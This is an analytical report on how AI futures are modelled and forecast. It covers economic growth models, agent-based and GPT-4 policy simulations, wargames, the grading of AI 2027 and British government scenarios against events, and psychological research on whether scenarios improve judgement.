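With capital fixed, output rises by 31% and the wage falls by 64%, even though people are still needed for almost a fifth of tasks. If capital doubles while automation reaches 70%, the wage rises by more than half. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and capital accumulation, and it proceeds differently in their four scenarios.

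| Scenario | Assumption about tasks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks become automatable each year, without end | Output grows about 2% a year, and wages keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks become automatable within 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks become automatable within 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years |
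| Bout of automation | A rapid burst, then a long tail of hard tasks | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

The dates are inputs. Korinek and Suh took the 5 and 20 years from a guess that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton made in 2023. Growth in the baseline AGI scenario eventually settles at 18% a year, and this too follows from numbers they chose:

$$\frac{0.50 - 0.04 - 0.10}{2} = 0.18$$

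The 0.50 is the yearly return on capital once labour is no longer scarce, 0.04 is people's impatience to consume, 0.10 is the rate at which capital wears out, and 2 is how strongly people prefer steady consumption. If the return were 0.40, growth would be 13% instead of 18%. The 18% is not an estimate of how fast the economy would grow with AGI.

The more durable result is that wages can rise forever if some tasks can never be automated and automation does not outpace investment. With these parameters, that means automating at most 18% of the remaining tasks a year. Even this result is fragile, because when Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, that receives 10% of income, wages in the business-as-usual case peak after about 10 years and labour stops being scarce after 25.

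### When growth pays for more AI

Korinek and Suh choose how fast the frontier moves. In GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, the speed depends on the economy:

1. The world invests part of its output in chips, data centres and research on hardware and software.
2. The investment increases effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more chips.
3. Larger training runs produce AI that can do more tasks.
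4. The remaining computing power runs "digital workers" on those tasks.
5. Output grows, which leaves more to invest.

The third step carries much of the weight. In *GATE* (2025), the technical paper, the automated fraction of tasks stays at a starting level f₀ until computing power passes a threshold. It then rises as

$$f = f_0 + (1-f_0)\left(1 - \frac{\log_{10}(T/C)}{\Delta}\right)$$

where C measures the computing power behind the most capable AI and T is the amount at which AI can do everything. Δ is the number of tenfold increases between the threshold and T. If f₀ were 10% and Δ were 6, each tenfold increase would automate another 15% of all tasks. The number of digital workers on a task is the computing power assigned to it divided by what one worker-equivalent needs. Output then depends on effective labour H (people and digital workers combined), capital K and a fixed resource F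 such as land:

$$Y = A\,H^{1-\alpha-\mu}K^{\alpha}F^{\mu}$$

The exponents set how much each input contributes. Tasks are complements here too, so unautomated work still slows growth.

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reports growth above 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. In the model, digital workers can multiply much faster than people, and by default displaced people move freely into the tasks that remain. Potlogea and Ho then added three restraints: developers who capture little of the benefit of their research, investors who doubt that full automation is possible, and workers who cannot change tasks. These slowed growth less than the modellers expected, and it was still 12% a year with 40% of tasks automated.

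Other results are hard to believe. With its default settings, GATE gives growth of 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely. It also puts world investment in AI at $25 trillion in 2025, about 50 times the $500 billion Stargate project. The model sets investment as a single planner would to maximise people's consumption over time, so the figure describes an ideal within the model, not what companies would do. Potlogea and Ho take the gap as a modest sign that the world invests too little in AI. Obstacles that GATE leaves out seem at least as good an explanation, since its digital workers can do physical jobs without robots.

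In *GATE* (2025), which announces the model, Epoch AI advises against reading its outputs as precise predictions. A more useful finding is that bottlenecks between tasks do not by themselves rule out very fast growth, though this assumes that enough computing power eventually automates everything. GATE also has no wages or prices, so a labour ministry could learn little from it about pay.

Modellers often handle uncertain inputs with Monte Carlo simulation, which runs a model many times with randomly drawn values. RAND did this for the years 2025 to 2045 and found that an economy using AI agents grew, on average, 3.8 percentage points faster per year than one that limited AI to tools. This method doesn't account for uncertainty about what the model leaves out. RAND assumed that developers solve AI's safety problems, but whether they will is one of the main things a government would want to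 know before choosing agents. Sarma and colleagues want institutions independent of the forecasters to stress-test influential AI models, as happens in climate science.

Sometimes the choice of equations determines the result. In *Exploring the Societal and Economic Impacts of Artificial Intelligence*, Costa and Aparicio (2025) chose an S-shaped curve for economic growth rather than estimating one from economic data. They used AI and digital education as one input and added random noise. Growth in their simulation speeds up and then levels off because the curve has that shape.

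### What official bodies have done

Official exercises have been more cautious about numbers. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) describes one that the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the University of Virginia held in December 2025. Participants considered two five-year paths, both of which assumed rapid technical progress. In the baseline, regulation, infrastructure and slow-moving organisations hold back adoption. In the "runaway diffusion" path, firms automate services and industry quickly and job losses come early.

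On either path, governments could collect less tax on wages just as they needed to spend more on social support. Share prices could also rise well before the productivity gains arrived. Participants in an earlier session of the same workshop said that if investors expect very fast growth, interest rates may rise in advance, which would hurt heavily indebted governments first. These are expert judgements about where strain would appear. They do not cover the possibility that AI progress stalls, because the organisers ruled that out.

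Central banks mostly work with smaller effects. Insurance Journal's *Bank of Canada Sees AI as Possible Boost to Country’s Ailing Productivity* (2026) quotes a policymaker at the bank who says its projections already include "limited gains" from AI. SEACEN's *Economics of Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Monetary Policy*, written for central banks, describes scenarios of limited diffusion, broad automation and transformative AI. Limited diffusion would require only minor updates to the banks' existing models. Transformative AI would require rethinking basic economic relationships, so a bank cannot safely calculate its effects by putting larger numbers into its usual model.

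Economists' own growth forecasts are also far below those of the fast models. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* asked economists about a world in which, by 2030, AI matches highly competent chief executives and robots run autonomous factories. They gave it a 14% chance on average. The median economist expected American growth of 3.5% a year in that world, compared with 2.5% in their overall forecast. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario has growth of 15% a year, and it doesn't include the robots. The economists may be allowing for obstacles that the models omit, or they may have found the scenario hard to take at face value, but the survey can't separate these explanations.

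The same economists expected unemployment to differ little between slow and rapid AI progress. Money and Banking, an economics website, concludes that central banks will have to decide on interest rates before they can tell from unemployment which scenario has arrived. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, however, unemployment would be obvious.

### Simulated people and simulated laws

Models with one or two types of worker cannot show differences within each group. In an agent-based simulation, a programmer instead creates many simulated people or firms, gives each one rules of behaviour, and lets them interact to see what pattern emerges. In *Occupational mobility and automation* (2021), Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues let simulated workers move between occupations along routes taken from data on real job changes. Workers' prospects depended on demand for their own occupation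 and on which others they could reach. The modellers supplied the routes and the automation shock, and the simulation produced an uneven pattern of unemployment that an average for all office workers would conceal.

Researchers can use language models to simulate behaviour that is hard to write down as rules. In *Simulating Policy Impacts*, Barnett, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2024) used GPT-4 to explore the effects of Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which sets transparency duties such as labelling AI-generated content. They began with 50 kinds of harm from generative AI in the news, taken from *Anticipating Impacts*, and asked GPT-4 to write three short stories about each, set in the United States in 2029. They then gave GPT-4 the text of Article 50 and had it rewrite every story as if the law were in force.

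Two of the researchers checked whether the stories showed the intended harm and dropped 11 kinds of harm that too few stories showed, which left 117 pairs. The researchers recruited 234 people in the United States, had six of them read each pair, and asked for ratings from 1 to 5. The average severity rating was 3.66 for the original stories and 0.38 lower for the rewritten ones. Readers also thought the harm in the rewritten stories would affect somewhat fewer people.

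| Theme | Change in perceived severity with the law |
|---|---|
| Legal rights (copyright only) | −0.89 |
| Autonomy | −0.72 |
| Labour | −0.63 |
| Political | −0.56 |
| Well-being | −0.44 |
| Trustworthiness | −0.36 |
| Media quality | −0.34 |
| Education, security, social cohesion | No significant change |

These numbers measure what readers thought of GPT-4's stories, but GPT-4 made up the law's effect. In one story, a fabricated scandal forces a candidate out of an election. In the rewritten version, the article carries an "AI-generated" label, and news consumers all pay attention to the fact-checkers. A legislator mainly needs to know whether real readers would do that, but in the story this is only an assumption. Readers found both versions about equally plausible, so their plausibility judgments offer little protection against a wrong guess.

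The method is more useful for generating questions. For example, severity rose slightly in stories about media fatigue, perhaps because labels give people one more thing to read. That rise could be chance, but a regulator could test it with real labels. People also need to give the model a list of harms. When Barnett and colleagues asked for stories about well-being in general, GPT-4 wrote about mental harm 90% of the time and never about physical harm.

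### Games with human players

Simulated people cannot show how ministers or company heads would bargain under pressure, so some researchers have real people play those roles. In the game Intelligence Rising, teams act as governments and AI companies, choosing research and policies turn by turn. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on facilitators' experience of 43 games over four years. In these games, races between developers repeatedly destabilised the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to maintain them. Cybersecurity was often important, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

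RAND's *Robot Insurgency* exercise covers a single crisis instead of years of competition. Players act as senior American security officials after a major cyberattack and must discuss a response before they know whether a foreign state, another group or an AI system is responsible.

The designers of such games decide how fast AI improves, how much a lead is worth and how many resources safety work takes. If the rules reward the team that develops advanced AI first, any race that follows is partly a product of the rules. The players' choices are the observations, and a choice that many groups make under the same rules deserves more attention than one dramatic session. However, the facilitators of Intelligence Rising were describing from memory games they had run themselves, and players face no real-world consequences for breaking a treaty. A stronger test would change one rule at a time, for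 example by making treaty violations easier to detect, and compare how often agreements survive.

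## How have published AI scenarios compared with events?

Comparing a scenario with events is the only way to test its assumptions, because models and games can only show what follows from them. *AI 2027* is the easiest scenario to check because it gives dates and numbers. Most government scenario sets are harder to check because they describe a range of outcomes for 2030, and would be wrong only if the actual outcome fell outside that range.

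### How the authors graded *AI 2027*

In AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote AI 2027, estimated a pace for each measurable prediction. A pace of 1 means events are moving as fast as the scenario predicted, and 0.5 means half as fast.

OpenAI's valuation, for example, was $300 billion when the scenario came out in April 2025. In the scenario, valuations reached $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI got there in October, after six months, so events moved at roughly 2/6, or 0.33, of the scenario's pace. Rounding matters a great deal over such short periods. Counted from early April, the end of June is three months away and the start of October is six, which gives 0.5 instead.

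AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged these results by category and got roughly 65% of the predicted pace. If they had weighted the 15 predictions equally, the mean would have been 75% and the median 84%. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, which was mostly growing on schedule, and they thought that category deserved less weight. Their choice lowered the score, which is some reassurance that they did not grade their own forecast too generously.

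AI 2027 describes AI going from fully automating coding to superintelligence between January and December 2027, 21 to 32 months after the scenario's publication. If progress runs at 0.65 times the scenario's pace, dividing by 0.65 gives 32 to 49 months, or December 2027 to May 2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo then moved the range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

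The grade of 65% is close to what Kokotajlo expected when the scenario came out. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, his median for the takeoff had already moved to 2028, but the team left the story in 2027, partly "because it would be annoying to change". Mid-2027 was 27 months away and mid-2028 was 39, so his median implied progress at about 69% of the scenario's pace.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put progress at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, and Kokotajlo used 75% as his working figure. Some of the rise may have come from leaving out the older predictions, including those for mid-2025 test scores, where progress had been very slow.

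The accuracy of individual predictions varied widely around the average. A survey found no change in how much the public thinks about AI, and AI Futures Project called its forecast on this its biggest error. The mid-2026 chapter, in which China's government merges the country's AI projects, also looks wrong so far. The scenario was more accurate about Chinese models, which it put about six months behind the leading American model, compared with a measured gap of about seven months.

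Many of the vaguer predictions held up, though some were easy to get right. For example, the description of how companies train their models was already true at publication, as the authors admit. They expected one company to lead its rivals by three to nine months, but by February they estimated the lead at no more than two months.

### The measure that matters most

The takeoff in *AI 2027* depends on uplift, the speed-up in AI research that comes from using AI. The group estimated in early 2026 that uplift was 17% of what the scenario called for. Uplift is also the hardest quantity to measure. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, ran a randomised trial in which software developers took longer to complete tasks when they could use early-2025 AI tools. In a later survey, Anthropic's technical staff reported a median doubling of their coding speed.

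METR's trial, published after *AI 2027*, persuaded AI Futures Project that it had overestimated uplift at the start of 2025. By late 2025, the group thought uplift had only just reached the level it had originally estimated for the start of the year. It suggests that the grade is "arguably" too harsh, since uplift did grow during the year.

The evidence changed direction in autumn 2026, when METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which on a logarithmic scale is a speed-up of 2^0.8, or about 1.7 times. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that a speed-up of this size meant events were five months ahead of the story. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive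 model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

The authors have changed their dates as the evidence changed. In January 2026, the Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's own median from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August it moved again, to November 2027. His median is for the arrival of an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers. Because it shifted by two years within eight months, it is a poor basis for planning anything that takes a decade to build.

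In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) largely confirms METR's findings but objects to what the *AI 2027* team concluded from them. METR studied how much AI speeds up AI research. Whether that research then produces systems better than experts at nearly everything may depend on other things, such as data from fields outside AI. METR's report contains no evidence on those, so the most important claim in *AI 2027* has still not been assessed.

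### Outside graders

Authors who grade their own scenarios choose which predictions to count and how to interpret them, so outsiders have done their own checks. *Checking in on AI-2027* found that the predictions for August 2025 came true weeks late, in September.

A consultant in Hamburg with no ties to the authors is checking the scenario more systematically by tracking 53 of its predictions. By April 2026 the consultant had counted 14 as confirmed, 3 as ahead of schedule, 10 as on track, 4 as behind, 13 as just emerging and 9 as not yet testable. The first three groups total 27, or 51% of the predictions. That share rises to 61% without the untestable predictions and to 87% without the emerging ones as well, so it depends mostly on which predictions are counted.

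The same tracker shows risks arriving before the general abilities that were expected to produce them. Anthropic reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown software flaws on its own, about a year before a model does so in the scenario. If this pattern is real, a ministry that waits for test scores to reach the scenario's levels will prepare for cyberattacks too late. But the grader wants to create urgency about AI safety, which could make them more likely to notice early risks. The grader also uses the authors' own grades as a reference point, so the two results are not fully independent.

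Former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published the essay *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Two years later, the maintainer of a public scorecard judged eight of its predictions. The maintainer rated three as on track, including a huge rise in investment, and one as wrong. Two were rated open, including the prediction that AI would be able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027, and two were rated too early to judge.

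Aschenbrenner's one clear miss was his prediction that freely available models would fade while American companies kept a lasting technical lead. By mid-2026 the best Chinese open models were three to six months behind. The grader concedes that the prediction was right on a narrow reading, since the very best models are still proprietary. The grader chose a broader reading because the essay's case for guarding AI secrets depends on it. Grading prose requires such choices, but the scorecard does state in advance what would reverse each verdict. The grader would reconsider this one if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two generations of models. The grader disclosed relying heavily on Claude to collect the evidence.

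Kokotajlo's reputation rests partly on an earlier story, *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021). He had meant to continue it to AGI but stopped at 2026. He has since acknowledged that AI propaganda was less effective than he had feared. Some other developments came sooner than he expected. He predicted that AI would match experts at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but Meta's Cicero system played at roughly that level in 2022.

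*AI 2027* cites past forecasting successes as one of its foundations. But people still read the 2021 story because much of it came true, while other scenarios from that year have been forgotten. *AI 2027* is a fairer test because it became famous before anyone knew how accurate it would be.

### The British scenarios

The Government Office for Science has not graded its 2023 scenarios, but its list of changes made in 2026 shows which parts had become outdated.

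| 2023 scenario | 2026 successor | Main changes in score |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Access up from 1 to 2, adoption down from 2 to 1 |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability down from 3 to 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption up from 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | Safety down from 4 to 1, cooperation down from 2 to 1 |

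The change to adoption in the third row corrects a mistake that could have been found without waiting for events. The 2023 team had combined only moderate use of AI with job losses on a scale that would require many firms to use it. The second row shows a different kind of change, from continued progress in the 2023 "Wild West" scenario to a slowdown in its successor. The office also dropped the idea that AI might simply disappoint, because companies could find new uses for existing systems even if progress slowed.

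Several developments had forced the revision. Chatbots had become agents that carry out long tasks, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a cheap and capable system in January 2025, and the American government had shifted its priority from safety to growth. The office also cites METR's figures for the length of software tasks that AI completes about half the time, which rose from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. This 180-fold increase implies a doubling time of about three months, less than half the seven months that the OECD used.

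The office built the first set of scenarios for 2030 in 2023 but published it only in April 2025, so it was well over a year old when outside readers received it. The delay also weakens any later claim of success, because a prediction is convincing only if people could read it before the event.

### When events pass the lower edge

The 2026 scenarios were published in June, and the mildest, Slow Burn, has so far matched events least well. In that scenario, AI in 2030 remains "limited at producing novel insights", and AI has the same limit in Open Frontier. Both scenarios score 1 for capability, the lowest score on the office's scale, which means their AI systems cannot drive scientific breakthroughs autonomously.

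On 6 October 2026, less than four months after publication, OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous claim about how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof uses a completely new construction. Later that month Anthropic published an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the belief that a basic logic problem takes exponentially long to solve. Its paper, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), says an internal Claude model found the core idea with no human input. In December, the blog *Matemáticas y sus fronteras* reported that another internal model had settled the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces.

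In mathematics, AI has passed the lower end of the office's range of scenarios. A model that finds a new construction without help has produced a novel insight, in the ordinary sense, and driven a breakthrough. The office can partly defend Slow Burn, because even in that scenario AI outperforms experts where answers are easy to verify, and a computer can check a proof. The mathematical results don't affect Slow Burn's other limits on AI, such as weakness at setting goals, negotiating and keeping skills learned after release.

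Individual forecasters were surprised too. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its author's January prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. Within months the author thought the prediction had failed, although the case was less clear on closer inspection.

Abilities of this kind rarely disappear, so a lower limit on what AI can do in 2030 is wrong as soon as AI exceeds it. Nobody can show that an upper limit was too high until 2030 arrives. Officials therefore no longer have a slow-progress scenario for scientific research, although progress could still slow down before it reaches Take-Off. A research council that tested its plans only against Slow Burn should redo the test now.

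Slow Burn is still useful for other purposes. Its job losses are small because firms are cautious and voters are hostile, as well as because AI is weak, and a mathematical proof doesn't change the firms' caution or the voters' hostility. It would be sensible to raise the AI capability in the scenario and keep adoption low. The set would then include a future it now lacks, in which AI is very capable but few organisations use it.

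### How forecasters did on 2025

Numerical forecasts for 2025 can be judged more precisely. Epoch AI reviewed a survey in which 421 people predicted AI's progress during that year. Most said they had experience in AI, generally five years or less. Half expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

| Question for the end of 2025 | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
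|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research tasks (RE-Bench; human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Programming problems (SWE-bench Verified) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Security competition tasks (Cybench) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Simple computer use (OSWorld) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Very hard mathematics (FrontierMath) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
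| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The test scores were close to the forecasts, except in security. Some of the starting figures rose soon after the survey opened, when OpenAI announced its o3 model, so people who answered late could already see part of the progress.

Revenue was the largest numerical miss. Many forecasters expected it to double or triple, but it grew 4.8-fold from about $6.4 billion. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but even tripling the correct one would have given only $19.2 billion. Governments mostly need forecasts of AI's effects in the world. Forecasters did worse on these than on test scores, probably in part because they had much less past data to extrapolate from.

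Forecasters in the survey also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk ratings. The median estimates were 60% for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks, and 65% for models acting autonomously. OpenAI raised all three. The Brier score for these estimates is (0.16 + 0.49 + 0.12)/3, or about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, but the result is a reason not to assume that people who predict test scores well also predict dangers well.

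People who expected human-level machines before 2030 did about as well on the survey as people who expected them later. Similarly, *AI 2027* could match events in its first year and still be wrong about later years if rival views predict the same first year. Sarma and colleagues cite an older analysis of 95 predictions about when advanced AI would arrive, in which experts' dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed.

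### Is a set without probabilities defective?

Nobody can calculate a Brier score for the British scenarios, because the office gave no probabilities. The scenarios can also overlap or turn into one another, so almost any outcome would be compatible with the set. Critics can still check whether each scenario is internally consistent and whether events stayed within the set's range, and some events have fallen outside it.

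Even that test is imprecise, because "lowest plausible" has no agreed meaning. Suppose the office had given a range for each of its six uncertainties, each with a 90% chance of containing the outcome. If the uncertainties were independent, there would be a 47% chance (1 − 0.9⁶) of at least one outcome falling outside its range, so one breach would not be a serious failure. At 99%, that chance would be only 6%, and a breach would be a serious mistake. Without a stated probability, readers can't tell which standard to apply.

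This hardly matters to an official testing a plan, since even an unlikely future can expose a weakness. It matters more when the same team publishes its next set of scenarios and a minister asks how far to trust them. The office could easily fix this by keeping probabilities out of its narratives and attaching them to the ends of its scales instead, for example a 5% chance that AI in 2030 is weaker than in Slow Burn. Readers could then score those probabilities against events, and the narratives would be just as useful.

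### Scenarios that change what they describe

Checking a scenario against events assumes that the scenario did not affect them. Sarma and colleagues use the term reflexivity for cases where it did. Their example is Moore's law, which began as an observation about how quickly computer chips were improving. The American semiconductor industry then used it as the baseline for its technology plans, and firms feared falling behind if they did not keep pace with it. Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". The industry clearly coordinated around the forecast, but it is harder to establish whether chips improved faster as a result, because there is no comparable industry that developed without it.

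There is evidence that AI scenarios have attracted attention, including from lawmakers, but not that they have changed how any company builds AI. The AI Futures Project published proposals for American regulation in August 2026, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. In November the group called for a pause in the development of the most advanced AI. The scenarios could also backfire, since a vivid account of a race with China may persuade some readers to race faster.

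A warning is hard to grade because it can change what it predicts. If *AI 2027* led governments to slow AI down, its dates would be wrong, but its authors would welcome the result. Since August they have dealt with this by forecasting what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, which separates their view of the technology from their view of politics. But if governments do intervene, nobody will be able to score the forecast, because its condition will not have been met.

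### Whose interests shape the assumptions?

Chatham House, a British policy institute, argues that the assumptions behind AI policy are rarely neutral and tend to serve particular groups. The same concern applies to AI scenarios. Companies that sell AI benefit if governments believe it will soon be powerful, and groups that want a pause benefit if governments believe it will soon be dangerous. Both have an interest in assuming fast progress, so their agreement that progress will be fast is weak evidence that it will be.

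However, a scenario writer's interest in the outcome is a reason to check the assumptions, not proof that they are false. British civil servants had no product to sell and were not campaigning for a pause, yet they set their lower limit for AI too low. The campaigners' scenario predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025, but by late 2026 events roughly matched it, or were even ahead of it, on the measure the campaigners cared about most. A ministry that judged the two sets of scenarios by their writers' motives would have been misled about both.

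Chatham House recommends labelling assumptions clearly and estimating the losses a policy would cause if they proved wrong. A plan that relies on steady improvement in AI should therefore estimate the losses if improvement stops. The institute also wants non-technical people to take part, because they may see effects that engineers miss.

Sarma and colleagues want forecasters to be independent of the organisations whose future they predict. Their example is FrontierMath, one of the tests in the 2025 survey. OpenAI paid for its development and had access to most of the problems and solutions. The contributing mathematicians learned this only when OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. The field is so small that independence is rare. Epoch AI, which built FrontierMath, reviewed the survey with the AI Futures Project, and Kokotajlo commented on the report by Sarma and colleagues. A government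 that commissions scenarios could avoid some of these problems by appointing the graders and setting the criteria on the day of publication, before anyone knows whom the results will favour.

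## Do scenarios improve people's judgement of the future?

A scenario that turns out to be wrong could still be worth writing if it made its readers better at judging what might happen. Psychologists and management researchers have tested this since the early 1980s and found that scenarios readily change people's minds, but often by making unlikely futures seem more likely than they are.

### Why detail makes a story more convincing

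Suppose a story about AI and office work has five steps: agents become reliable, large firms adopt them, those firms stop hiring juniors, smaller firms follow, and youth unemployment doubles. If each step is 80% likely given the ones before, the whole story has a 33% chance (0.8⁵). Adding an equally likely sixth step, such as a tax change that speeds up adoption, lowers the chance to 26%. Youth unemployment could also double for other reasons, so that outcome is at least as likely as any story that ends with it.

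People often judge an event together with a possible cause to be more likely than the event alone, an error that the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman called the conjunction fallacy in 1983. They tested students and 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Half of each group estimated the chance that an event would happen in 1983, and the other half estimated the chance of the same event together with a possible cause.

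| Who judged | Event | Event alone | Event with a cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A North American flood that drowns over 1,000 people (cause: a Californian earthquake) | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations (cause: a Soviet invasion of Poland) | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | American oil consumption falls by 30% (cause: a dramatic rise in oil prices) | 0.22% | 0.36% |

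The figures are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers. Forecasters rated an invasion followed by a diplomatic break more than three times as likely as a diplomatic break for any reason. No forecaster saw both versions, so none contradicted themselves. A minister who reads one detailed narrative likewise has no bare version to compare it with. But all the events were very unlikely, so the experiment doesn't show how much a good story would raise an estimate that started at 30%.

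People seem to overestimate the probability of two events occurring together in large part because they see one as a cause of the other. Tversky and Kahneman asked students about a man chosen at random for a health survey, and 58% wrongly thought it more probable that he had had a heart attack and was over 55 than that he had had a heart attack. When the age was that of a different man, only 29% made the same kind of error. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together, and that the first probability, which is higher, pulls up their estimate of the second. Scenario writers spend most of their effort on linking causes to effects, so a better-written scenario may mislead its readers more.

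Changing the question reduces the error. In another version of the health survey, 65% of students made it when they estimated percentages, 25% when they estimated how many of 100 men fitted each description, and 11% when they also had to estimate the number of men over 55 first. A team presenting AI scenarios could likewise ask readers to judge each step before the whole story. The benefit might be smaller, though, because 100 versions of 2030 are harder to picture than 100 men in a survey.

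### When the branches add up to more than 100%

Reading several scenarios should stop any one story from dominating, but it also tends to raise people's probability estimates. When people divide a future into specific branches, they tend to give the branches a higher total probability than they gave the undivided future, an effect called unpacking. For example, an official might put the chance of mass job losses from AI at 20%. With no new information, the same official might then give 12% for losses mainly in offices, 8% for losses mainly in transport and factories, and 10% for losses spread across the economy, a total of 30%.

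The political psychologist Philip Tetlock studied this effect for his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He had experts imagine many ways Canada might break up or Japan's economy might develop. *Mind Wide Open*, an account of the results by the economist Bryan Caplan, reports that the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, but the average total for Canada was 158% afterwards. The experts also raised their estimates for events that never happened, so their forecasts became less accurate.

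Tetlock calls experts "foxes" if they draw on many ideas and criticise their own views, and "hedgehogs" if they fit events into one big theory. Foxes usually forecast better. In the scenario exercises, however, foxes who specialised in the topic made the largest errors, because they took every possibility seriously while hedgehogs dismissed the odd ones. LeCompte adds, in a review with the same title as Tetlock's book, *Expert Political Judgment*, that the effect was stronger for scenarios of change than for scenarios of continuity. More detail also strengthened the effect.

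Dividing every estimate by 1.58 would bring the total back to 100%, but it wouldn't correct the estimates if the exercise inflated some more than others. Suppose an expert starts by giving Canada a 60% chance of staying together and a 40% chance of breaking up. After the exercise, the figures are 63% and 95%, which add up to 158%. Rescaling gives 40% and 60%. The total is now correct, but the expert thinks Canada will probably break up, just from imagining how it could.

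Probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes cannot add up to more than 100%, so a total of 158% is wrong whatever happens later. The evidence that scenarios reduce accuracy is weaker, and LeCompte describes it as limited. Canada stayed together, so any exercise that made people take its break-up seriously was bound to lower their accuracy scores. But Quebec's voters rejected independence by only about one percentage point in 1995, and a slightly different result could have made the same experts' forecasts look accurate. A fair test of accuracy would need many topics, including some where dramatic change did occur.

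People tend to remember their old forecasts as more accurate than they were. Scenario exercises about the past, in which experts thought through conditions as they stood at the time, partly corrected the experts' memories of what they had predicted.

### Do scenarios make people less overconfident?

Consultants often recommend scenarios to reduce overconfidence. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three earlier experiments on how scenarios affect managers' judgement, and all three used students.

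Two of the three studies measured confidence and reached opposite conclusions. In 1993 Paul Schoemaker asked business students to forecast quantities such as profit margins and to give a range around each forecast. After using scenarios, they gave wider ranges, suggesting they had become less sure. In 1996 Kuhn and Sniezek asked psychology students to forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population over five decades. Students who had read scenarios were more confident than a control group who had not. Schoemaker had no control group, so some of his students might have widened their ranges simply because they were answering again. His students also knew more about their topics, which could explain the difference.

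Widening forecast ranges improves calibration when the ranges were too narrow, for example when someone's 90% ranges contain the true value only half the time. If the ranges already contain it nine times out of ten, widening them only makes the forecasts less informative. Researchers have to compare the ranges with outcomes to tell which has happened.

In the third experiment, by Meissner and Wulf in 2013, scenarios made students less likely to be swayed by how a choice was worded. The students also rated their own decisions as better.

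### How experts changed their investment advice

Phadnis and colleagues ran three workshops to test experienced people on real decisions. The workshops were for American transport agencies planning freight investments for the next 30 years, and the participants included transport executives, owners of haulage firms and government planners. In the first two workshops, each participant answered the same questionnaire three times: a few days before the workshop, after a morning spent on one scenario, and after an afternoon comparing all the scenarios. Each time, participants said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were.

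Experts who saw scenarios changed many of their judgements, but their overall confidence stayed about the same. At an ocean port, they revised 198 of 285 judgements after seeing all the scenarios, while their average confidence went from 81.1% to 81.4%. At a state transport department, they revised 189 of 343, again with no significant overall change in confidence. Neither result supports the idea that scenarios correct overconfidence.

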